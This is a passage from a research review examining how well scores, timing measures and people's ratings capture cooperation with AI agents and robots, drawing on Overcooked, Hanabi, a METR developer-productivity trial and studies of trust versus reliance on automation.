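In Forced Coordination, the onions and dishes are on one side of a counter, and the pots and serving area are on the other. Every soup takes three onions and one dish, so someone has to pass four items across the counter. Each soup earns 20 points, so a team needs one hand-over for every five points it scores. The table compares this prediction with the averages that Biswas and colleagues report for teams with human partners.

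| Agent | Forced Coordination: points | Hand-overs needed for those points | Constructive interdependences | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive interdependences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.87 | 11.4 | 11.37 | 76.21 | 1.89 |
| MEP | 44.10 | 8.8 | 8.69 | 50.00 | 0.92 |
| HSP | 60.55 | 12.1 | 12.05 | 41.11 | 1.38 |
| FCP | 35.34 | 7.1 | 7.06 | 22.55 | 0.97 |

The predicted and reported figures for Forced Coordination agree to within 2%. In that kitchen, counting constructive interdependences is almost the same as counting soups and multiplying by four. Biswas and colleagues conclude that points can be a reliable proxy for cooperation where the task requires it, but the floor plan would produce a strong correlation between points and interdependences however well or badly the partners worked together.

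If anything, 0.81 is low, since this arithmetic predicts a value close to 1. The counts for COLE paired with a copy of itself are also too low. That pair averaged 200 points, which takes 40 hand-overs, but only 30.43 constructive interdependences. Either the software missed some or the two averages came from different sets of games. The Forced Coordination results may be most useful as a check on the software, because this is the only kitchen where the right answer is known in advance. The software passes this check on average when the partners are human.

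Counter Circuit has a weaker version of the same problem. A hand-over is constructive only if the team serves the soup, so a team with no points can't have any constructive interdependences, however many onions it passed. That pushes the correlation up, and even so it is only 0.19. But most teams there had only one or two constructive interdependences, and with so little variation a strong correlation is unlikely.

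Biswas and colleagues make a good case that points do not show cooperation in Counter Circuit. The floor plan lets one cook do everything, and pairs such as COLE's and HSP's earned equal points with very different numbers of hand-overs. The paper's further claim, that these agents mostly fail to cooperate, depends much more on whether constructive interdependence is a good measure of cooperation.

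*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) instead tests agents only in kitchens where a high score requires the partners to work together, including Forced Coordination. A high score there is better evidence of cooperation. But these tests only show whether an agent can cooperate when it has to. An agent that ignores its partner whenever it has its own onion dispenser could still do well.

### What a count of hand-overs leaves out

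Constructive interdependence is also a proxy. Organisation researchers distinguish pooled interdependence, where members do separate parts that add up, from sequential and reciprocal interdependence, where work passes between members. Biswas and colleagues cover only the last two. Counter Circuit has two pots, so two cooks could each take one, stay on their own side and serve a lot of soup without handing anything over.

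Under joint activity theory, this is not cooperation if each cook would have done the same thing anyway. But dividing the work can take a lot of attention to the partner. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), people moved a cartoon figure around a screen to complete five or six tasks with a simulated robot. Either partner could do some tasks alone, while others needed both at once.

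Liu and colleagues compared three robots. One stuck to its original plan unless that plan became impossible. Another made a new plan each time the person reached a task. The third predicted where the person was heading and changed its plan before they arrived. To make the prediction, it gave each task a probability, then raised the probability of the tasks the person moved closer to. If the person set off for a task the robot had assigned to itself, the robot could go somewhere else.

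Teams with the predictive robot finished faster, the robot did a larger share of the tasks, and people preferred working with it. On tasks that one partner could do alone, there were no hand-overs. Counting hand-overs would therefore give both the stubborn robot and the predictive one a score of zero on those tasks, although only the predictive one adjusted to where the person was going.

Keeping out of a partner's way, for example in a narrow passage, is also hard to count because no object changes hands. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) measures part of this by counting collisions between person and agent per soup delivered. This detects an agent that bumps into people, but it also gives a perfect score to an agent that stands in a corner all game while the person delivers the soup.

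Biswas and colleagues could reply that their definition isn't limited to objects. They also describe an imaginary search-and-rescue game in which a nurse needs 20 time steps to treat a victim, or 100 if the room is on fire. They count a firefighter putting out the fire as an interdependence, because "fire extinguished" is a precondition for fast treatment. A researcher could add "passage clear" to the list of facts in Overcooked in the same way. The measure can therefore detect a kind of help only if the researcher thought to include the relevant facts.

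In another example from the same game, a nurse gives a medical kit to a police officer to free her own hands, gets it back later and uses it to treat a victim. The exchange helped, but it is a loop because the kit returned to the nurse in the same state. Biswas and colleagues solve this by labelling the kit "passed temporarily", so that its state has changed. The label works, but somebody has to decide which temporary transfers were useful. That is close to deciding which ones were cooperative, which the software was supposed to do.

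Other researchers count contributions, such as how many dishes each partner delivers. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people playing Overcooked with an agent gradually took over more of the deliveries while the team's performance stayed flat. The delivery counts show a shift in roles that the score misses, but they don't show whether the partners agreed on the shift or the person got tired of waiting.

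### Idle time, overlap and delay

Robotics researchers have an older set of behavioural measures, based on timing. *Evaluating fluency in human–robot collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) defines fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team, and sets out four objective measures of it. *MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel) explains them with a packing job in which a robot can't deliver a box until a person has sealed it.

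Human idle time and robot idle time are the time each partner spends doing nothing. Concurrent activity is the time both spend working at once. Functional delay is the gap between the end of one partner's task and the start of the other's next task that depends on it. The delay is two seconds if the robot starts to deliver the box two seconds after the person seals it, and minus two if the robot anticipates the person and starts moving two seconds before. Researchers often report all four as percentages of the total time, as *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) does.

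The next table applies these measures to three invented games in Counter Circuit. Each team serves three soups.

| Measure | The person does everything while the program stands still | Each cook works at a separate pot | The person passes onions, and the program cooks and serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Constructive interdependences | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Human idle time | Almost none | Almost none | Some |
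| Program idle time | The whole game | Almost none | Some |
| Concurrent activity | None | Almost the whole game | Most of the game |
| Functional delay | No hand-overs to time | No hand-overs to time | Short if the program is prompt |

Human idle time is very low in the first game because the person does all the work. Robot idle time detects a program that stands still, but not one that keeps busy with useless errands. Concurrent activity is highest when the cooks work side by side and never meet. Functional delay comes closest to measuring what matters in joint activity theory, because partners who can predict each other waste less time between steps. But it exists only where one partner's task depends on the other's, so a team with one quick hand-over in the whole game could have a better average delay than a team with nine.

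Constructive interdependence can't distinguish the first game from the second, and concurrent activity does little to distinguish the second from the third, but the two measures together distinguish all three. Neither measure shows whether the cooks in the second game chose their pots with each other in mind. To find out, a researcher would have to change what one cook does and see whether the other adjusts, much as Liu and colleagues changed what their robots knew about the person's goal.

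Timing measures also depend on things other than the partnership. In *Grip-that-there* (2021), a study of ways to divide tasks between a person and a robot, concurrent activity was mostly higher in the task that needed more coordination, which was unexpected because coordinating usually means some waiting. This was probably because the robot took longer over each action than the person did, which left fewer chances for them to work at the same time when their tasks were independent.

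The layout of the kitchen also affects the results. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) generated new Overcooked kitchens and found very different divisions of work and fluency scores, even though the robot ran the same algorithm in all of them. Biswas and colleagues criticise timing measures for being sensitive to the layout, but their own count of constructive interdependences has the same weakness. COLE averaged 11.37 of them with people in one kitchen and 1.89 in the other.

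Hoffman tested his measures by showing people videos of a simulated person and robot at work and asking how fluent the teamwork looked. Isaacson and colleagues report that functional delay correlated most strongly with the viewers' opinions. Human idle time also correlated with them, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not. Researchers normally treat idleness as a sign of poor fluency, but *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) reports that viewers found the team more fluent when the person idled more. Hoffman guessed that they saw the chance to rest as a benefit.

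Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot, showing each version to about 50 people. They varied the timing and asked viewers how much they agreed with eight statements about the team, but most of the ratings barely changed. Raising the person's idle time from 73% to 86% of the task made no difference to the ratings of seven statements, and functional delay had only weak effects on two.

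Viewers agreed more that the team "worked fluently together" when the videos showed the partners spending more time working simultaneously and less time both standing still. This was the clearest result, and the data were about 18 times as likely if the fluency ratings differed between videos as if they did not. But the same videos had no clear effect on whether viewers thought the robot was trustworthy, cooperative or committed to the team's success.

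These viewers had nothing at stake in the task. Isaacson and colleagues suspect that an idle robot may bother the person working beside it much more than it bothers someone watching a simulation.

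## Do people's ratings of a machine partner match how well they work together?

People who play alongside a machine have more reason to notice its faults than people who watch a video, so their ratings are a fairer test of perception scores. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, the game of hidden cards and limited hints that Attig and colleagues used to test their scales. Players score up to 25 points by adding cards to five piles in ascending order, and the game ends early if they play three wrong cards.

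### Similar scores, different ratings

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game by trial and error, with points as the reward, in training designed to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

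Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.709), but when people compared the agents directly, they favoured SmartBot on every question except the one about mental workload. They also thought it was the better player. After each game, they had rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. Agreement that "the team is playing well" correlated at 0.28 with the score, so the two shared about 8% of their variance. Ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score.

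With only 29 people, the similar scores don't show that the agents were equally good. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three then gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

All three were experienced players. The 19 more experienced people generally rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly.

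### What predicts a teamwork rating?

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*) looked for properties of an agent that would predict how people rate it and that developers could measure without recruiting anyone. They had a large pool of agents play 125 games in each pairing, and calculated average scores and several statistics about each agent's moves. Then they tested eight of the agents with 241 people.

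Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, again without knowing which agent was which. Siu and colleagues left the first game of each set out of the analysis. They paid people a dollar per point of their average score to give them a reason to care about points. After each set, people rated eight statements about how it had gone. Siu and colleagues added up the ratings for six of these to get a teamwork rating. The six statements covered good teamwork, mutual understanding, trust, predictability and how well the team would do in future.

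The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with that rating. One of the eight agents picked its moves at random, so Siu and colleagues report the results with and without it. They could not distinguish the values marked with an asterisk from zero.

| Measure of the agent | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score in games with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
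| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind (learned agents only) | – | 0.23 |
| Score with agents of other kinds | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| Variety of its moves | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Variety of its responses to a partner's moves | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| How far one player's move predicts the partner's next move (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How far a move means the same thing in every situation | −0.03* | −0.22 |
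| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card it knows is unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06* |
| How often it plays a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The random agent averaged about one point with a copy of itself, and people gave it the lowest ratings. Including it strengthens most of the correlations, because almost any measure can separate a very poor partner from a competent one. It also misleadingly makes people seem to like agents that knowingly play unplayable cards, because the random agent lost so quickly that it rarely had the chance to make that mistake. The right-hand column is the relevant one for a developer choosing between competent agents.

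Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts its teamwork ratings better than its score with people does. Their table only partly supports this. Across all eight agents, scores with copies of the same agent (0.45) and with other kinds of agent (0.37) correlate more strongly with the ratings than scores with people (0.35). Without the random agent, both correlations are lower than the one for people, which is 0.20. Only scores with separately trained agents of the same kind still have a higher correlation, at 0.23. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the two figures cover different sets of agents, because the 0.23 excludes the rule-based ones.

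The comparison is also uneven because an agent's score with other machines is an average over many games, while each person's score comes from only three. In Hanabi, an unlucky deal can make a perfect score impossible, and this kind of random error weakens a correlation. But each machine-only measure has only one value per agent, so the right-hand column depends on at most seven agents, however many people rated them.

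It is safer to conclude that points earned with people only weakly predicted the ratings. Points explained about 12% of the variance in ratings when the random agent was included and 4% when it was excluded, even though people were paid for each point.

People's ratings agreed better with their scores when Siu and colleagues compared whole agents. Other-Play and a similar agent called Any-Play did best with unfamiliar machines, averaging about 16 points, but people rated both low and scored fewer points with them than with three agents trained by off-belief learning. This method starts from play based only on the information in the game, without private conventions. The off-belief agents also received some of the highest ratings. In this comparison, ratings were a better guide to how well an agent played with people than its scores with other machines were.

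SmartBot and Other-Play got similar teamwork ratings in the larger experiment. Siu and colleagues see this as agreeing with their earlier experiment, but it doesn't fit well with the clear preference for SmartBot there. The difference may be because the larger experiment included many beginners. Most people in the earlier one were experienced players, and its few novices had rated the two agents about equally.

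### Moves that make sense

Points explain little of the teamwork rating, so people may be responding to whether they can follow what their partner is doing. The correlations alone can't establish this, because the teamwork rating includes statements about predictability and understanding.

Siu and colleagues got better evidence by giving people a button they could press whenever their partner's last move seemed "questionable", a word the researchers deliberately left undefined. When people pressed it after the agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. When they pressed it after a discard, 13% of the time the agent had enough information to tell that the discarded card was playable. In games between machines, the non-random agents made each of these mistakes on at most about 1% of turns.

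Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in discards of playable cards is associated with a 9-point drop on their 35-point teamwork rating. This figure should not be taken literally, because it extrapolates well beyond the data. None of the non-random agents discarded playable cards on more than about 0.5% of turns.

People also gave higher ratings to agents that made a wider variety of moves. This is compatible with a preference for predictability, because a good partner hints, plays and discards at different times, and someone who follows the game can see why. An agent that discarded a card on every turn would be predictable but useless. Siu and colleagues expect that people might well prefer a repetitive partner in other work, such as manufacturing.

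If players want to follow their partner's reasoning, that would also explain why experienced players disliked Other-Play the most. Some versions of it use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, which a human player would be unlikely to guess. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely largely on recognising familiar situations, which is less useful with an unpredictable partner.

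People who give a machine partner lower ratings for confusing moves can end up penalizing good moves too. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that people first thought was a mistake and later saw as the one that allowed it to win. If a Hanabi agent made a move like that, its partner might give it a lower rating and never find out why the move was good.

### Ratings of finished work

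People who use AI at work usually end up with a finished product, which might make the partnership easier to judge. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) examines 184 sessions in which people and an AI agent planned a trip, analysed a table of data or wrote a section on related research. It also examines 42 sessions in which students used a chatbot to test a hypothesis about a large dataset and plot the result.

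In the first group of sessions, ratings of the outcome, the agent and the communication correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.62. Imai and colleagues chose not to measure quality with these ratings. They wanted to find out whether people notice when a good result has taken too much effort, and using ratings to define a good result would have meant partly checking the questionnaire against itself.

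A language model graded each finished product from 1 to 5 against written criteria. To check the model's grades, two of the authors graded a sample by hand. Their grades correlated with the model's at 0.68 in the first group of sessions and 0.74 in the second. The two authors' grades correlated with each other at 0.81.

People's ratings had almost no relation to the grades. Across six kinds of rating, the correlations ran from −0.09 to 0.14. The highest was for ratings of the outcome, which sounds like the same thing as quality. Some of the other correlations come from only about 40 sessions, so they can't rule out a modest relationship.

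This pattern worried Campbell and Fiske, but it doesn't show that the people were wrong. The criteria for a top-graded trip include a named restaurant for every meal, and a traveller who likes to wander and find somewhere to eat might reasonably be less impressed.

Imai and colleagues also estimated the effort of each session by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the person wrote, plus half of those that the agent wrote, since reading is usually faster than writing. Among travel plans with the top grade, the estimated effort ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference.

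If people considered effort in their ratings, they should give lower ratings to sessions that took more effort for the same grade. Only satisfaction clearly fell as effort rose, with a correlation of −0.24. Students' confidence in their result rose with effort, with a correlation of 0.41, perhaps because they felt more committed to work that had taken longer or had used the extra messages to check it. A developer who asked about satisfaction and one who asked about confidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same long conversation.

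### Developers who felt faster

Quality is partly a matter of taste, but whether a tool saves time has a definite answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared people's beliefs about whether AI tools saved time with the results of a randomised trial.

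Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025.

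| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time. Outside experts predicted the result no better than the developers did. Economists predicted 39% less time, and machine learning researchers 38% less.

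The developers were quite good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But a correlation can be high even when every forecast is too low. Suppose three tasks take 60, 120 and 180 minutes with AI, and the developer forecasts 40, 80 and 120. The correlation is +1, even though each forecast is a third too short. A researcher who looked only at correlations would have thought the developers were fairly well informed, and would have missed that they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

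The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long each task took, although Becker and colleagues checked some reports against screen recordings. Remembering how long a task took is much easier than estimating how much time AI saved, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI and compares the times.

The developers may have been judging how much effort the work took. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some found this less tiring. Becker and colleagues found unclear evidence on whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

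They also warned against applying the result to other settings. The participants were experts working on large projects they knew extremely well, and AI could help much more with unfamiliar code.

The 19% slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects developers' speed. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who had returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

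METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that METR's data were only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

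The developers' expectations may have been more accurate in the second experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Other estimates are far higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the amount of code produced that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of researchers at the AI company Anthropic. He assumed that each line was as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

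### When ratings and performance agree

Ratings and performance improved together when Liu and colleagues compared their fixed, reactive and predictive robots. Each of their 196 participants played 15 rounds with each kind of robot. For half of them, the predictive robot inferred the person's goal from their movements and was wrong about 27% of the time. For the other half, the software gave the robot the goal.

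| Comparison | Time saved per round | Rise in average rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot instead of fixed | 0.52 seconds | 0.72 |
| Guessing robot instead of reactive | 0.47 seconds | 0.91 |
| Informed robot instead of reactive | 0.69 seconds | 1.44 |

The robot study's design made ratings more likely to match performance than the designs of the other studies did. The robots differed only in how they adapted to the person, and each participant tried all three kinds on the same layouts, with a timer on the screen. The Hanabi agents differed in many ways at once, and the developers never saw how long a task would have taken under the other condition.

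The adaptation was also easy to see because it reduced how often people and the robot competed for the same task. This happened 18% of the time with the fixed robot, 9% with the guessing robot, and 1.5% with the informed one. Such conflicts are easier to notice than a difference of half a second per round.

Liu and colleagues compared averages for each robot, so their results don't show whether the people who finished fastest also gave the highest ratings. Ratings of capability, contribution, fluency, perceptiveness and trust also rose almost in parallel from one robot to the next, which may be a halo effect.

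The guessing robot completed slightly more tasks than the informed one, but people rated it 0.36 points lower, so the ratings did not simply follow how much work the robot did.

### Would you work with it again?

Liu and colleagues also asked people which robot they would choose if they had to repeat the experiment with only one. The answer is useful even if it doesn't match the team's results. A defender of ratings can say that they measure quite well whether people want to work with the machine again, and that they were never meant to measure performance.

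Siu and colleagues similarly argue that experts are likely to be the first people to use AI in many kinds of work, so a machine that experts dislike may never be adopted, even if it would perform well. Imai and colleagues accept users' ratings as a measure of quality for services meant to give users what they want.

METR's trouble recruiting developers shows how much this kind of preference can matter. Developers declined to join a study because they did not want to work without AI. Their preference was strong enough to spoil the experiment, whether or not AI made them faster.

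Researchers still need to check what people say they would choose against what they do choose. In Hanabi, a researcher could let people pick their partner for a few more games and pay them for each point. The three players who did well with Other-Play might have changed their minds if preferring SmartBot had cost them money. If they still chose SmartBot, an employer who assigned them Other-Play because of its scores would have reason to doubt that they would keep using it for long.

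## Does saying you trust a machine predict relying on it?

For more than thirty years, automation researchers have compared what people say about a machine, usually in a trust rating, with how much they rely on it. Relying on a machine means acting on its output or leaving a task to it. A pilot relies on an autopilot by switching it on, and a doctor relies on a diagnostic program by accepting its diagnosis. If trust ratings predicted reliance well, a designer could learn from a short questionnaire how people would use a new system.

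### An attitude and an act

The dominant definition of trust, which Kohn and colleagues also use, comes from a 2004 article by Lee and See. It describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, or who loses nothing if it fails, doesn't need to trust it.

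Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a machine. A nurse with six patients may leave a pump on its automatic setting, even if she doesn't much trust it, because she has no time to adjust it by hand. A taxi driver may think highly of a route planner but ignore it because he knows the streets better. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) traces the idea about self-confidence to experiments from the 1990s. In Patton's own simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves.

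Risk gives people a reason to check even an excellent machine. But they may accept an answer they doubt if checking it would take an hour. Risk and the effort of checking can change how much people rely on a machine without changing how much they trust it, although risk often changes both.

Authors use different terms. Patton uses "dependence" for acting on a machine in general and "reliance" for a narrower case. In her terms, a person who acts when an alarm sounds is complying with it, and a person who carries on as normal while it stays silent is relying on it. Both are reliance in the broad sense, but the distinction is useful because false alarms mainly make people ignore alarms, while missed dangers mainly make them doubt that silence means safety.

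### A low average with a wide spread

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on how closely trust and reliance correlate. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

Patton's dissertation contains an earlier version of the review, with figures. She found 14 articles on the relationship between trust and reliance, and lists 25 correlations from ten of them. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15, though she also gives the average as 0.13 in her discussion. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in reliance.

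The 0.71 comes from six people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Another correlation in the same article, also from six people, is −0.16. An experiment by Chien and colleagues is more informative because it had 360 people. The correlation was 0.30 with a low degree of automation and 0.09 with a high one. The average may be slightly too high because, as Patton notes, one article reported the value of its significant correlation but not the value of a nonsignificant one.

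Correlations like these show whether people who trust a machine more also use it more. A designer may care more about whether people will increase their use of a machine once improvements raise their trust in it. Suppose Ana rates an aid 4 out of 10 but follows it 80% of the time because she is busy, while Ben rates it 7 and follows it 60% of the time because he enjoys doing the task himself. The developer then makes the aid more accurate. Ana now rates it 6 and follows it 85% of the time, and Ben rates it 9 and follows it 65% of the time. Both trust the aid more and rely on it more than before, but Ben still relies on it less than Ana does, even though he trusts it more.

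Patton and Wickens separately reviewed experiments that varied how often the machine was right. (Researchers call this the machine's reliability, which is different from the reliability of a score.) Making a machine more accurate raised trust ratings twice as much as it raised reliance, comparing effect sizes, which measure changes against the spread of the scores. So a developer who judged an improvement by trust ratings alone would probably expect too large a change in use.

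Trust may still partly explain why people use accurate machines more. Patton cites several studies in which trust statistically accounted for some of the link between a machine's accuracy and people's reliance on it. She adds that these studies don't settle how strongly trust and reliance are related.

### Ships, coloured squares and cockpits

Some experiments have found a much closer link. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship past another one. A decision aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. After 40 encounters, the students filled in a questionnaire that included a ten-point rating of how much they had trusted the aid to give accurate advice.

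In the first experiment, with 72 students, trust correlated at 0.45 with how often they had followed the advice. In the second, with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 for those who also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation and 0.67 for the others. Pharmer and colleagues call these values relatively low, because even 0.67 leaves more than half of the variance in reliance unexplained, but they are very high compared with Patton's average.

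The study's design probably helped trust ratings predict reliance. The students had one aid and one job, and the trust question was about the same advice they had been accepting or rejecting. They also rated their trust after making all their choices, on a form that asked whether they had followed the advice. Someone who remembers following it nearly every time may conclude that they must have trusted it, so relying on the aid may itself have raised some of the ratings.

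Even here, students' choices depended on more than trust. In the first experiment, they followed 82% of the aid's correct recommendations to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left. The experimenters had taught them a navigation rule that normally favours turning right, to pass behind the other ship. The same students were using the same aid, so a single trust rating can't explain the difference.

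Trust and reliance diverged in an experiment on judging colours. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged whether blue or orange squares were more common in grids with a 51 to 49 split. Each person gave an answer, saw the machine's answer and could then switch. Over 300 trials, the machine's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten trials, people rated how much they could trust the machine.

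Holland and colleagues measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the machine's answer. Reliance rose in the group whose machine was improving and fell in the other group, but trust ratings did not change detectably in either.

The evidence for that second finding is weaker than it sounds. The two groups' trends clearly differed from each other, but neither clearly differed from zero. Switching rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials in one group (p = 0.15) and fell by about 3 in the other (p = 0.05).

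The accuracy of people's final answers followed the machine's much more closely, and Holland and colleagues suggest this may also mean that people relied on it. But final accuracy would have followed the machine's even if reliance had stayed constant. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone and, whatever the machine's accuracy, switches to its answer in half of all disagreements. If the machine is right 50% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the final answers are right 55% of the time. If the machine is always right, they are right 80% of the time.

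The flat trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback to tell how well they were doing. If so, they would also have struggled to tell how well the machine was doing. The result conflicts with the review by Patton and Wickens, in which trust responded to accuracy more strongly than reliance did.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, comes closer to real work. In it, 17 Army aviators did four tasks at once in a simulator, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any of the tasks to automation whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. They filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation before the trials and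 a 12-item trust checklist after each one.

Neither questionnaire predicted how long aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted a prompt. Scores on the general questionnaire did predict scores on the other one, the checklist.

How often aviators switched on the automation depended heavily on the task. With 17 aviators and four trials, there were 68 chances to switch it on for each task. Aviators did so unprompted 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking a target, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% accurate as when it was 90% accurate, with no detectable difference, though five minutes may be too short for them to notice the change in accuracy.

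Ranes and colleagues conclude that stated trust and use were unrelated, but their sample of 17 people is too small to show this. A true correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected in a sample that size. Another weakness is that their trust score adds up all 12 checklist items. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) reports that the items form two groups, trust and distrust, and that scores on the two are far from perfectly opposed. Its analysis doesn't support combining them into one total.

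The aviators left automation on for longer when they had switched it on themselves than when they had accepted a prompt. Ranes and colleagues see this as a sign that people care about making the decision themselves. A more mundane explanation is that a prompt appears only after performance has slipped, when less of the five minutes remains.

Greater risk can reduce both trust in a machine and reliance on it. In Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek's *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), 40 people took two drives in a simulated self-driving car, where they could watch YouTube. The first drive was in sunny weather. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and people believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. They reported less trust this time, took over from the car more often and paid more attention to the driving.

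That doesn't show that lower trust caused them to take over. The rain and the money may have affected both measures directly, and the swerves gave drivers a good reason to think less of the car. Everyone also did the low-risk drive first, so some of the difference could come from the order.

In *When To Seek Help* (2024), each extra point of rated trust went with an extra 0.63 points of self-rated reliance. Both ratings came from questionnaires, so the result doesn't show whether trust predicts actual reliance.

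| Study | Trust | Reliance | Did they go together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues | Rating at the end of the session | Share of recommendations followed | Yes, across people (0.45 to 0.67) |
| Holland and colleagues | Rating every ten trials | Share of disagreements in which people switched to the machine's answer | No, only reliance changed with accuracy |
| Ranes and colleagues | General questionnaire, and a checklist after each trial | Time with automation on, switching it on, accepting prompts | No detectable link |
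| Ebinger and colleagues | Rating eight times per drive | Leaving the car in control, watching the driving less | Yes, both fell when risk rose |
| *When To Seek Help* | Rating | Rating | Yes, but both are survey answers |

The link between trust and behaviour was strongest for the students, who had little to consider apart from whether the advice was good, and undetectable for the aviators, who had to divide their attention among several tasks. This fits the idea that trust matters less when many other things affect reliance, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

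Workload doesn't always raise reliance either. The aviators accepted more prompts when they were busier, but the students followed the aid less often on harder problems, 81% of the time on the easiest and 64% on the hardest. Pharmer and colleagues think the students trusted the aid less on hard problems because it made more mistakes on them. That is plausible, but they can't check it because they measured trust only once, at the end.

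### Watching the eyes

Researchers have also tried to measure trust through eye movements, on the theory that someone who trusts a machine has less need to watch it. Patton averaged three correlations between trust and looking at the automation, taken from one study of 35 people and one of six. The average was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. She suggests that looking may be the best behavioural measure of trust, although it shares only about 10% of its variance with trust ratings. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust* combines three experiments and also reports a negative correlation.

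Patton excluded a third study from the −0.31 figure because it measured checking differently. People could ask to see more information before accepting or rejecting the machine's advice, and asking correlated positively with trust, at 0.35. She points out that clicking for information and then making sense of it takes much more effort than a glance. The effort required may therefore change which people check, so researchers can't assume that every kind of checking is a sign of distrust.

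People also look at a machine less when they are busy. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which a heavier load made people look less at the automated task but didn't change their trust or reliance. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under a heavier workload looked at the automation less and trusted it less. A researcher who took less looking as a sign of more trust would have concluded in both experiments that trust had risen.

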